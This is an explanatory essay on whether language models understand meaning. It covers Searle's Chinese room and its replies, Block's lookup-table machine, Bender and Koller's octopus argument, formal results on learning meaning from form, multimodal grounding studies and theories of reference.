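Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. The robot reply therefore gives the computer a body, with a camera and limbs. Searle first points out that this concedes his main claim, since it adds contact with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this, and the symbols mean as little to him as before.

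The robot reply does make this concession, and several of its supporters accept it. But putting the man in the robot repeats the weak step in Searle's answer to the systems reply, because the man's ignorance of what the camera records doesn't show that the robot can't see. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, objected that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and things, so his failure to understand doesn't show that every link would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right link was. Philosophers call the problem of finding it the symbol grounding problem.

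The brain simulator reply instead imagines a program that reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads the story. According to this reply, if we deny that the computer understands the story, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle replaces the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He considers it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

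In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood no Chinese. He has no such report from the water pipes, so he has to rely on the feeling that plumbing can't understand. We might feel the same about neurons if we didn't know what they do. His comparison with a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anything wet, doesn't help much either, because some simulations do have the property in question. A simulated chess player, for example, can beat a human opponent.

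The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. He pointed out that you would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said. This doesn't refute Searle, since a gradual change can still make a difference. But it is hard to say which chip would remove the meaning, or how anyone could find out.

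### Other minds

According to the other minds reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so we should say that a computer that behaves the same way understands it too. Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. In his view, what he attributes to them can't be just a computation and its output, because those can occur without understanding.

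This distinction is fair, but it depends on the Chinese room argument having shown that computation can occur without understanding. It also helps little with unfamiliar cases. Searle says we attribute mental states to dogs and monkeys partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. With visitors from another planet, we might have only their behaviour to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further difficulty that natural selection could not have favoured understanding if creatures without it could behave exactly like creatures with it. Searle could reply that in animals the processes that produce the behaviour also produce the understanding, so the two evolved together. But that makes understanding a by-product, which is an odd way to describe the ability to follow a story.

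### Original and derived intentionality

Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something. Searle distinguishes original intentionality from derived intentionality. A belief that it is raining is about the weather in its own right, so its intentionality is original. The written sentence "It is raining" is about the weather only because people use and interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Searle thinks any intentionality in a computer is derived. A computer can print "4" when someone enters "2 plus 2", but only the people who program and use it take the symbol to mean four.

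Searle applies the same reasoning to the claim that brains and computers both process information. If processing information requires understanding it, computers don't do it. If no understanding is required, stomachs and rainstorms also process information, and the comparison with brains shows nothing. Searle is right to warn against inferring that a system understands information because it carries it. But he also says that information in the sense that doesn't require understanding depends on an observer. Dretske's tree rings are a counterexample, because they carry information without one.

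Daniel Dennett denied that anything has original intentionality. In his view, saying that someone believes it is raining is a method for predicting what they will do, such as take an umbrella, and the same method works for some machines. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he also argued from evolution, using the example of a robot built to protect its owner during several centuries of hibernation. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger, and on Searle's view its "thoughts" about danger have only derived intentionality, because they serve the owner's purposes. But natural selection built our brains in much the same way, to preserve our genes, so if the robot's intentionality is derived because something else designed it for a purpose, ours is too.

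One can reply that natural selection doesn't interpret anything, so we have nobody to derive our intentionality from. That may be right, but the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights doesn't interpret anything either, which makes it harder to dismiss a trained network's intentionality as merely derived.

A position between Searle's and Dennett's is that what something represents depends on how it came to exist, not on how people interpret it. A photograph of Turing, for example, is of Turing even if everyone who looks at it thinks it shows someone else. Dretske required that an internal state get its role through natural selection or learning. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add, and that people add by using them. But according to the encyclopedia entry, his theory seems to allow genuine content in an artificial system that has learned.

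### Understanding and consciousness

The 1980 paper is mainly about understanding, but in 2010 Searle wrote that it had shown that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". He had come to hold that intentional states must at least be capable of becoming conscious. Understanding and consciousness are easy to confuse in the Chinese room because the man can mean two things when he says he doesn't understand Chinese. He may mean that he has no experience of understanding it, such as a foreign sentence suddenly making sense. Or he may mean that he can't connect the words with anything. For example, he can't retell the story in English or use the Chinese word for a hamburger to order one.

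Only the missing experience concerns consciousness. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. You have the conscious experience of hearing and understanding "10 and 14", but you answer "12". Arguably, you understood the question, since you treated it correctly in every way. We also say that dogs and toddlers understand some words without first settling what their experience is like. Terry Horgan, a philosopher who sides with Searle, thinks the real lesson of the room is that original intentionality requires conscious states. Dennett thought Searle had confused the claim that meaning can't come from syntax with the claim that *consciousness* of meaning can't.

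If understanding means grasping what words are about and how facts bear on each other, one can ask whether a model understands without deciding whether it is conscious. The Chinese room argument is then less persuasive, because much of its appeal comes from imagining what it would be like to be the man in the room, which mostly concerns conscious experience.

### A machine that looks up every reply

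Searle says little about what is in his rulebook. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with only one rule, which is to look up the reply. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone says. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar objection to Turing's test in 1956.

A typist can produce only a finite number of texts in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing every such text that is a conversation in which one side responds sensibly. To give the responses a consistent personality, they write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

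The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But the machine would be just as stupid if its table had come into existence by cosmic accident, without any programmers, because the way it processes a question would still be too simple.

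Block concludes that whether a response is intelligent depends partly on how the system produced it. This conclusion is much narrower than Searle's, because it rules out only certain ways of producing the answers. Block allows that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that Martians whose minds worked differently from ours could be too.

Nobody could build the table. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives

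(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations,

while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers can save space by writing only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so that only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities. This still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. If every atom could store one reply, there would be enough for the judge's first five sentences, which can occur in 10⁷⁵ combinations, but not for the sixth, which brings the number to 10⁹⁰.

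Block hopes that a smaller vocabulary and tricks such as imitating the lapses of a bored human might make a version of the machine possible. But even if the judge had only ten options at each turn, the table would need 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. To reduce the options that far, the machine would have to recognise when thousands of differently worded remarks call for the same reply, which is more than looking things up.

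Block's main answer is that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. He is right that if someone defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, a single conceivable exception refutes the definition. But people who think that a good conversationalist understands are usually treating the conversation as evidence, not offering a definition. Evidence depends on what could actually have produced it, and a table couldn't have. Block's machine therefore refutes the definition but casts little doubt on the ordinary inference from conversation to understanding.

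Dennett proposed adding to the definition a requirement that the system avoid this explosion in the resources it needs. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also objected that some version of his machine might qualify if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, while humans might not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether.

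The same arithmetic shows that a language model isn't a table. A model with 8 billion weights can store only about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 34,000 or so of the 10¹⁵ possible opening remarks, so it must compute nearly all of its replies. But it could still be a much larger version of the "bag of tricks" that Block describes in a machine that needs less storage than the table. That machine has some stored conversations and tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

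### When the rulebook is a trained network

Suppose the rulebook in Searle's room contains the weights of a language model. The man converts the Chinese symbols to numbers by looking them up in a list, then multiplies and adds until he has a probability for each possible next token. With 8 billion weights, he needs about 8 billion multiplications per token. At one a second, without sleep, each token would take him about 250 years.

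Dennett thought such slowness mattered, because a creature that can't respond in time isn't intelligent in any practical sense. Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we don't understand our own languages. Slowness can still mislead us. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared the room to a person who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to see. Nobody can picture 250 years of multiplication per token, so our sense that it couldn't add up to understanding is weak evidence.

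Schank's programmers wrote their restaurant script themselves, and the program could handle only a few kinds of story. By 2015 Schank himself was saying that no computer can understand what you tell it. A language model gets its rules from training rather than from programmers. No single weight is specific to hamburgers, and the trained model can answer questions about situations nobody prepared it for.

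None of this affects the premise that minds have contents or the premise that programs are formal. The man can do the arithmetic by recognising the shapes of digits, whether a person or an algorithm chose the numbers. Searle allowed "any formal program you like".

The change does weaken the case for the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In the original room, the rules were about Chinese characters, and the man could see that nothing in them connected those characters with food. In the new room, nearly all the numbers he writes down are intermediate results that don't correspond to any word. Patterns across thousands of them could represent hamburgers without his being able to notice, so his ignorance reveals about as much about whether the system understands as a single neuron's ignorance would about whether a brain does. The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark argued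 similarly around 1990. They agreed with Searle about programs like Schank's, but thought he was wrong about networks.

The change also makes it harder to claim, as Searle did, that a computer's intentionality exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. Nobody put the features for Texas into Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its users never see them. Researchers had to discover them, and swapping Texas for California could have shown that their interpretation was wrong. Searle could still say that the features mean nothing to the model, but he would need a reason other than that people had assigned their meaning.

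The journalist Robert Wright goes further, arguing in his Nonzero essay *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models have "fatally undermined" the Chinese room. His book *The God Test* also has a chapter called "The Elements of Understanding" (Wright 2026). In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said that nobody tells a model what words mean. It learns to predict text that is gibberish to it, and once it does this well, its mathematics contains a representation of what the words mean. He compares training to evolution because both keep the changes in connections that improve performance, and he thinks training can therefore recreate some of what natural selection built into the brain.

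"Fatally" is too strong, because the man could run Wright's network and still not know any Chinese. The argument therefore survives as Searle stated it. Wright has a better case against the assumption that makes it so convincing, that the room contains nothing but squiggles. Mind Matters (2024) objected to an earlier version of Wright's view, arguing that the basic mechanism of language models isn't new. Predicting the next word does go back to Shannon, but his word-pair statistics had no internal states comparable to the Texas features.

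William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, rejects the premise about syntax. He has argued for many years that understanding is itself a kind of syntax, in which a system links symbols for words to other internal symbols that serve as its concepts. On this theory, a program could be enough for understanding. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, a survey of the current debate, Rapaport (2025) contrasts people who take passing Turing's test as a sign of thinking with people who follow Searle. Searle would ask what connects the internal symbols to hamburgers, and adding more links between symbols doesn't obviously answer that.

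Asking language models whether they understand doesn't help answer the question. In 2024 ChatGPT told Cole that it understood English words, and soon afterwards that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. Its training text contains decades of debate about Searle's argument, and post-training influences how a chatbot describes itself, so it could have produced either answer whether or not it understood anything.

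Searle's man also differs from a language model because he only follows ready-made rules and never tries to learn Chinese. The philosopher Tim Crane thought that if the man memorized the rules and went to live among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant, because he would see people using them to order food. It is much less clear what he could work out if he stayed in the room and received only more Chinese text.

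## The argument that form alone cannot teach meaning

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a similar predicament, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so the learner never reaches one they understand. Harnad thought a person who already spoke another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because they know the world and what people tend to write about it. Someone learning Chinese this way as a first language would have nowhere to start. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean anything to a system that can explain them only with other symbols.

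Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to perception and to define other words in terms of those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight.

Pretraining gives a language model far more text than any dictionary contains, but only text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no amount of text would be enough to teach a model meaning.

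### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M therefore consists of pairs (e, i), each made up of an expression and something a speaker can use it to convey or bring about. "Open the window!" goes with wanting a listener to open a certain window. To understand an expression is to work out i from e.

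Bender and Koller distinguish intent from conventional meaning, which stays the same across all uses of an expression. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the name conventionally stands for the emperor, but the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat. They argue that a system can learn neither intent nor conventional meaning from form alone.

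Their main illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with a similar pattern, so the octopus sends the same reply. A is satisfied, but only because A assumes the sender meant something by the words. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would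 fail here because the task requires connecting words with things.

Searle allowed that the man in the Chinese room could answer as well as a native speaker. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will eventually give answers that reveal its lack of understanding, so their argument can be partly tested. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They also suggested that no pure language model could do simple arithmetic. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen later gave GPT-3 similar prompts. It got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about bears.

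The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. The advice about bears is weaker evidence, because the web contains a lot of it and GPT-3 may have been reproducing some. Michael also points out that Bender and Koller meant the bear as an illustration of what the octopus lacks, not as a decisive test.

Another of Bender and Koller's examples shows more clearly what they think is missing. Suppose a model is trained on all the valid code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but never sees a program run. It is then asked to run one and give the output. They call this test ridiculous because someone who knows what Java code means can say what it does, but nothing in the training data shows how to get from a program to its output.

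The argument has roughly this form:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, such as a speaker's intent.
2. A system can learn a relation only if its training data contain enough information about both sides of it.
3. A language model trains only on form.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information about what is outside language.
5. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

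Researchers disagreed about this argument from the start. In a 2022 survey of language technology specialists, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

### Meaning as a relation to intent

Someone can know a lot about a word without being able to point to what it stands for. A person who has only read about coconuts may know that they grow on palms and have hard shells, but be unable to pick one out from a table of unfamiliar fruit. The philosopher Diego Marconi calls the first ability inferential and the second referential. Nothing in the story stops the octopus from acquiring the inferential ability. Bender and Koller would call the result a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning, while supporters of conceptual-role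 theories think such connections between words make up most of meaning. On this point, the dispute is partly about how to use the word "meaning".

The catapult example also tests more than language. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard objects that many English speakers couldn't give good advice on building a catapult, and nobody would conclude that they don't understand English.

Defining meaning by intent raises a further problem, because nobody observes intents directly. A child hears words, sees a situation and has to infer what the speaker wants. If learning meaning required observing both the words and the intent, children couldn't learn it either. Bender and Koller reply that children have evidence the octopus lacks, above all joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In one experiment, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned the name of an object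 from someone attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

This is good evidence about how children learn words, but much weaker evidence about what a machine can learn. Bender and Koller also cite an experiment by Patricia Kuhl, in which infants learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart by listening to a live speaker, but not by listening to television or radio. But telling sounds apart is a matter of form, and Bender and Koller accept that machines learn form from passive exposure. So a machine can learn at least some things from passive exposure that infants can't.

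### What text reveals about the world

Bender told TIME that a machine-learning system can't learn what isn't in its training data: "Otherwise you're expecting magic." That is true, but data can contain information about something without containing the thing itself, the way tree rings contain information about a tree's age.

Michael compares meaning to the hidden variables that statisticians routinely infer. Suppose a diary records only whether its author took an umbrella or sunglasses each day. A reader who knows nothing about weather could still work out that there are two kinds of day, that each tends to last several days, and how likely one is to follow the other. The reader would not know that one kind is wet. So the premise that data must contain information about both sides of a relation is plausible only if indirect evidence counts, and it is then an open question how much indirect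 evidence text contains.

Java code contains information about what programs do, because it often includes unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether a program works. A test might state that square(3) equals 9. Predicting the 9 from the preceding text amounts to working out what the program does. Bender and Koller considered unit tests and argued that a learner could use them only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which would already be partial grounding. Michael answers that the learner needs no special equipment, because tests come up as ordinary cases of predicting the next token. This seems right, since the correct number is the best prediction whether or not the training procedure marks the test as a test.

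English is messier because people write about what is worth mentioning. "Black sheep" is a common phrase although most sheep are white, and people write about flying pigs although pigs don't fly. A learner that took frequency in text for frequency in the world would make mistakes, such as overestimating how many sheep are black. Michael adds that programmers may have systematic habits in choosing what to test, and that someone who only reads their code may be unable to tell those habits from the rules of Java. A learner that can run programs it chooses can tell them apart.

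Michael's example about colour shows how far indirect evidence might go. The octopus learns from the cable where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of these scales are. Then it climbs ashore, and A shows it things that are light, dark, warm and so on. It can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

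During an online discussion of the paper, Bender agreed that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle get a long way by combining it with the patterns in language. If so, the conclusion that a model cannot learn meaning from form is too strong. The weaker claim that form alone leaves something out still stands, and the dispute is then about how much it leaves out.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick described a grid to GPT-3 in text and gave it a few examples of how words such as "left" and "north" applied there. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-3 then used other direction words correctly. It also succeeded when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole grid, so that every direction changed in a consistent way, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and needed only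 a few examples to apply that structure to a new setting. But the new setting was also described in text, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 could apply direction words to physical space.

### Matching words with things

Søgaard goes further than Michael, arguing that a learner might not need any initial link between words and the world. According to Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, his reason is that patterns in how words occur together are stable across languages and also match patterns in other kinds of data, such as images, because people everywhere talk about much the same world.

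A language model represents words as points in a space of many dimensions, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. Researchers have trained models separately on two languages, without a dictionary or translated text, and then rotated one set of points to fit the other. Søgaard reports that such methods often match more than 85% of words correctly. He suggests that a system could fit words to perceptions in the same way.

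He imagines a radio that hears only talk shows and has a camera with a single pixel. Suppose it has worked out from the talk that three colour words lie at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from each other, and its camera has recorded three colours at distances of 20, 30 and 40. Only one way of pairing the words with the colours preserves the proportions, so the radio could find it without anyone naming a colour in front of the camera. But if all three distances were equal, all six possible pairings would fit equally well, and more talk would not reveal which word meant red. The method therefore works only if the structure is irregular enough.

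Søgaard also ran an experiment with BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and ResNet, a network trained to classify photographs. He used some pairs of images and words to calculate a mapping from one network's points to the other's, then tested it on pairs he had left out. For 68% of the test images, the right word was among the 100 nearest out of 79,059 candidates, compared with about 0.13% for guessing. Larger language models did better.

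This shows that the two networks organise things in similar ways, but not that they can be matched without any correct pairs to start from, because the calculation began with some. ResNet had also learned from photographs that people had sorted into named categories, so its organisation already reflected human words to some extent.

Even a perfect match might not be enough. If the cracks in a ceiling happened to form an exact street plan of Canberra, a visitor could use them to find the parliament, but the cracks wouldn't be about Canberra. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, whose argument Rhee (2026) summarises in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, say that relations between words, however rich, don't explain how any word connects to something outside language. In their view, for an internal state to be about something, it must also have the right causal link to that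 thing and have acquired the function of carrying information about it.

The cracks match by accident, though, whereas the word "red" has its place among colour words because people have used it for red things. A match between a model's colour words and actual colours therefore has a causal history that goes back to the colours. The match alone doesn't show whether that history is of the right kind for the model's words to refer to colours.

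### What a learner can recover from assertions

Unit tests led Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, to ask a precise version of the question. They gave an imaginary learner more help than any real text could. It can take any two expressions, place them in any context, and ask whether they have the same value there. The answer is always correct:

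A(e, e′ | context) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in that context, and 0 otherwise.

The learner never sees the values themselves. After a limited number of questions, it must give each expression a code. A second program then receives the codes of two expressions, together with a context, and must determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context. This program can't ask questions, so the codes must contain all the information it needs about the expressions. If the two programs together are always right, the learner has *emulated* the language.

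The answer depends on whether the value of an expression changes with its context. In a *strongly transparent* language, an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, since "2+6" equals 8 both on its own and in "2+6+4" (reading from left to right). A language with variables is not, since x equals 2 after "x = 2" and 5 after "x = 5". English is not either, since the meaning of words like "she" depends on context.

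Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can emulate every strongly transparent language. To encode an expression, the learner goes through the possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first that has the same value as the expression. That string's position in the order is the expression's code.

For example, a language might have only digits and plus signs, and the list might begin 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The learner compares "2+2" with each item in turn and first finds a match at "4", the fifth item, so the code is 5. The expression "3+1" also gets the code 5, while "2+3" gets 6. The second program only has to check whether two codes are equal. The search always ends because every expression is in the list and matches itself.

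The theorem disproves the claim that assertions can never be enough, but the learner has only sorted expressions into groups of equal value. It groups "2+2" with "3+1", but nothing in its codes connects either expression with four coconuts. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is what words stand for in the world, an ungrounded system plainly doesn't have it. They were testing whether such a system can at least reproduce the relations between meanings.

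Without strong transparency, the guarantee disappears. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of languages made up of small programs like this one:

```
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

Other programs have a different number in place of the 7, or print "True" directly. M has a secret value, which may be any whole number or infinity. This value is the same throughout a language but differs between languages. leq() is true when the number in the program is below the secret value, and false otherwise.

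The learner can check, for any number, whether leq() has the same value as "True". If M is infinite, the answer is always yes. But the learner has to stop checking at some point. If the largest number it checks is 1,000, it gets the same answers whether M is infinite or 1,001, so it gives the expressions the same codes in both languages. If the program then contains the number 1,001, the expression 1,001 < M is true when M is infinite and false when M is 1,001. The second program receives the same codes and the same context in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of the two languages. The same problem arises for any learner, whatever number it stops at.

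A learner may still be able to emulate a language without strong transparency. If it knew the secret value in advance, it could do so easily. It also matters that the programs can contain numbers of any size and that Merrill and colleagues allow no mistakes. If the numbers went up only to a million, the learner could find the secret value in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range.

A more basic objection is that grounding wouldn't help. Someone who could run these programs would see "True" or "False" on the screen for each number they tried, which is exactly what the learner finds out by asking. After any finite number of runs, they couldn't tell an infinite M from a very large finite one either. The theorem is correct, but it relies on the fact that finite evidence can't settle a question about infinitely many cases. This limits every learner, including children, so the theorem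 gives little support to the view that learning from form is especially limited.

Transparency seems to matter in practice. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes small models trained only on expressions from an artificial logical language. The models learned to evaluate and compare expressions consistently when the language was strongly transparent, but did substantially worse when the researchers removed transparency and kept everything else the same. They did not fail completely, which suggests that expressions with changing values are harder, but not impossible, to learn from form.

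### Sensory knowledge from text

If text leaves something out, an obvious candidate is what people see, smell and do with their bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The human data came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words on seven general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete the thing named is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions with each of five body parts. A question might be how much one experiences "flower" by smelling, or with the torso.

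The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the people and ran each model four times. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less closely.

| Model | Main training data | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
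| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models trained only on text came close to people on some general features but on none of the sensory or bodily ones. Harnad would have expected this pattern. However, these models are now several years old, and the gap may partly reflect what people write down, since few texts mention what people do with their torsos.

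Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. It accounted for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Xu and colleagues warn that they could not isolate the effect of images because the companies publish little about how else the models differ.

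Most surprisingly, GPT-4's ratings for touch agreed with individual people's ratings more closely than those people agreed with each other, although GPT-4 had never touched anything. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from images may carry over to touch. A system without a sense of touch can evidently judge how much people experience something by touch, so the ratings measure knowledge about sensory experience rather than the experience itself.

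People who lack a sense show the same difference. Xie and Alanwar cite research on people born blind, who learn what animals look like largely through language. Their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people in most respects but differs on colour. Few would say that never having seen pink keeps a blind person from knowing what "flamingo" means. But blind people can touch and hear things and talk with others in a shared situation, so they can connect words to the world in many ways that the octopus cannot.

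Xie and Alanwar conclude that text contains the relations among words but not the perceptual content people attach to them, so a model can only infer that content from neighbouring words. This fits the evidence from blind people and most of Xu's results. It also explains why text could be a good guide to how colours relate to one another, as earlier studies of text-only models found, without conveying what any colour looks like.

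### Models trained on more than text

The premise that a language model trains only on form was accurate for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Bender and Koller defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. They explicitly exempted systems with other kinds of training, and allowed that a system might learn meaning from additional data to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. By that standard, their argument covers the pretraining of a text-only model but doesn't apply as it stands to the leading models of 2026.

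Post-training already goes beyond form. When people rank a model's answers, they judge partly on whether the user got what they wanted. The rankings therefore contain information about intent, but each answer adds only a little, and the people ranking may be guessing what the user wanted.

In a variant of their Java example, Bender and Koller describe a system that gets English text and a separate pile of photographs, and has to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They deliberately leave out any information about which words go with which pictures. Models that learn from captioned photographs have that information. Similarly, a model that writes programs, runs them and learns from the results has the pairs of programs and outputs that were missing from the Java example.

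Van Duijn and colleagues apply this to agents that use tools. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". They think this weakens the octopus argument, but they add that most of the feedback reaches the model as more text, and that it changes the weights only if developers train the model further on the record. They know of no study that has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents what words mean.

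A model that has the right data also may not use it to connect words with things. Xie and Alanwar tested six vision-language models on cases where the picture and the accompanying text disagreed. The models relied more on whichever was clearer, but less than they should have, and many answers copied the text.

They also trained a program to control a robot from camera images and written instructions. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, the program completed the right task in 97% of trials. In other scenes, the arrangement of the objects had always been enough to identify the task during training. When the researchers changed the instruction in those scenes, the program never completed the requested task. It had a camera, an arm and plenty of examples of words paired with actions, but it had never needed the words in those scenes, so it ignored them. A second type of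 program followed the changed instruction 28% of the time, so the result depends on how developers train the system. Cameras and tools make grounding possible, but a model learns to connect words with what it sees and does only where its training rewards using that connection.

Bender does not seem to have changed her position. In talks in 2025 and 2026 she still presented the octopus example and made the point that models like GPT-3 have only form as input. She also helped to popularise the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which join words by probability without reference to meaning. The objections do not refute her principle that a learner needs some evidence of what words are about. But the evidence can be indirect, and Bender and Koller underestimated how much of it text contains. The principle also leaves open whether the octopus itself has to meet a coconut before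 its word "coconut" can refer to one, or whether it is enough that the islanders have.

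## What makes words refer, and whether a model's words do

The octopus's word "coconut" raises the general question of what connects a word to the thing it picks out. Philosophers call this connection reference, and their theories of it disagree about whether a language model's words refer. To compare the theories, suppose a model writes "Peano was a mathematician". Giuseppe Peano, an Italian who died in 1932, is best known for his axioms for arithmetic. If the model's word "Peano" refers to him, the sentence is true. If it refers to nobody, the sentence is neither true nor false, although a reader may still learn something about Peano from it.

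Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases. In one, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that, but it is still about Peano, whereas the ants' trail isn't about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like Luke's message or the ants' trail.

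What a word refers to can differ from what its user has in mind. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of a neighbour who admires "that deerhound" while looking at a wolfhound. Her word stands for deerhounds, but she is talking about the wolfhound. A model's word could therefore refer to Peano even if the model has nobody in mind. Most of the debate is about the words rather than what the model has in mind.

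### Chains of use

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used cases like Luke's to undermine the long-held philosophical view that a name refers to whoever fits what its user believes. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read, in a very short article, that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel is the person who fits this belief, so on the older view Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and his message would be true. But his message is false, so something other than his beliefs must connect his word with Peano.

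Kripke's answer was that a name's history determines what it refers to. Someone names a baby, other people learn the name and pass it on, and eventually it reaches the article that Luke reads. Luke's word refers to Peano because this chain goes back to Peano.

Putnam applied a similar idea to words such as "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to different liquids because they had learned it around different liquids. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. They still say something false if they call an elm a beech, because they rely on experts to settle what "beech" stands for.

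Theories like these are *externalist*, meaning that what determines reference lies outside the speaker's mind. Cappelen and Dever point out in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that looking only at the person who says "John is in Paris" won't reveal what "Paris" refers to.

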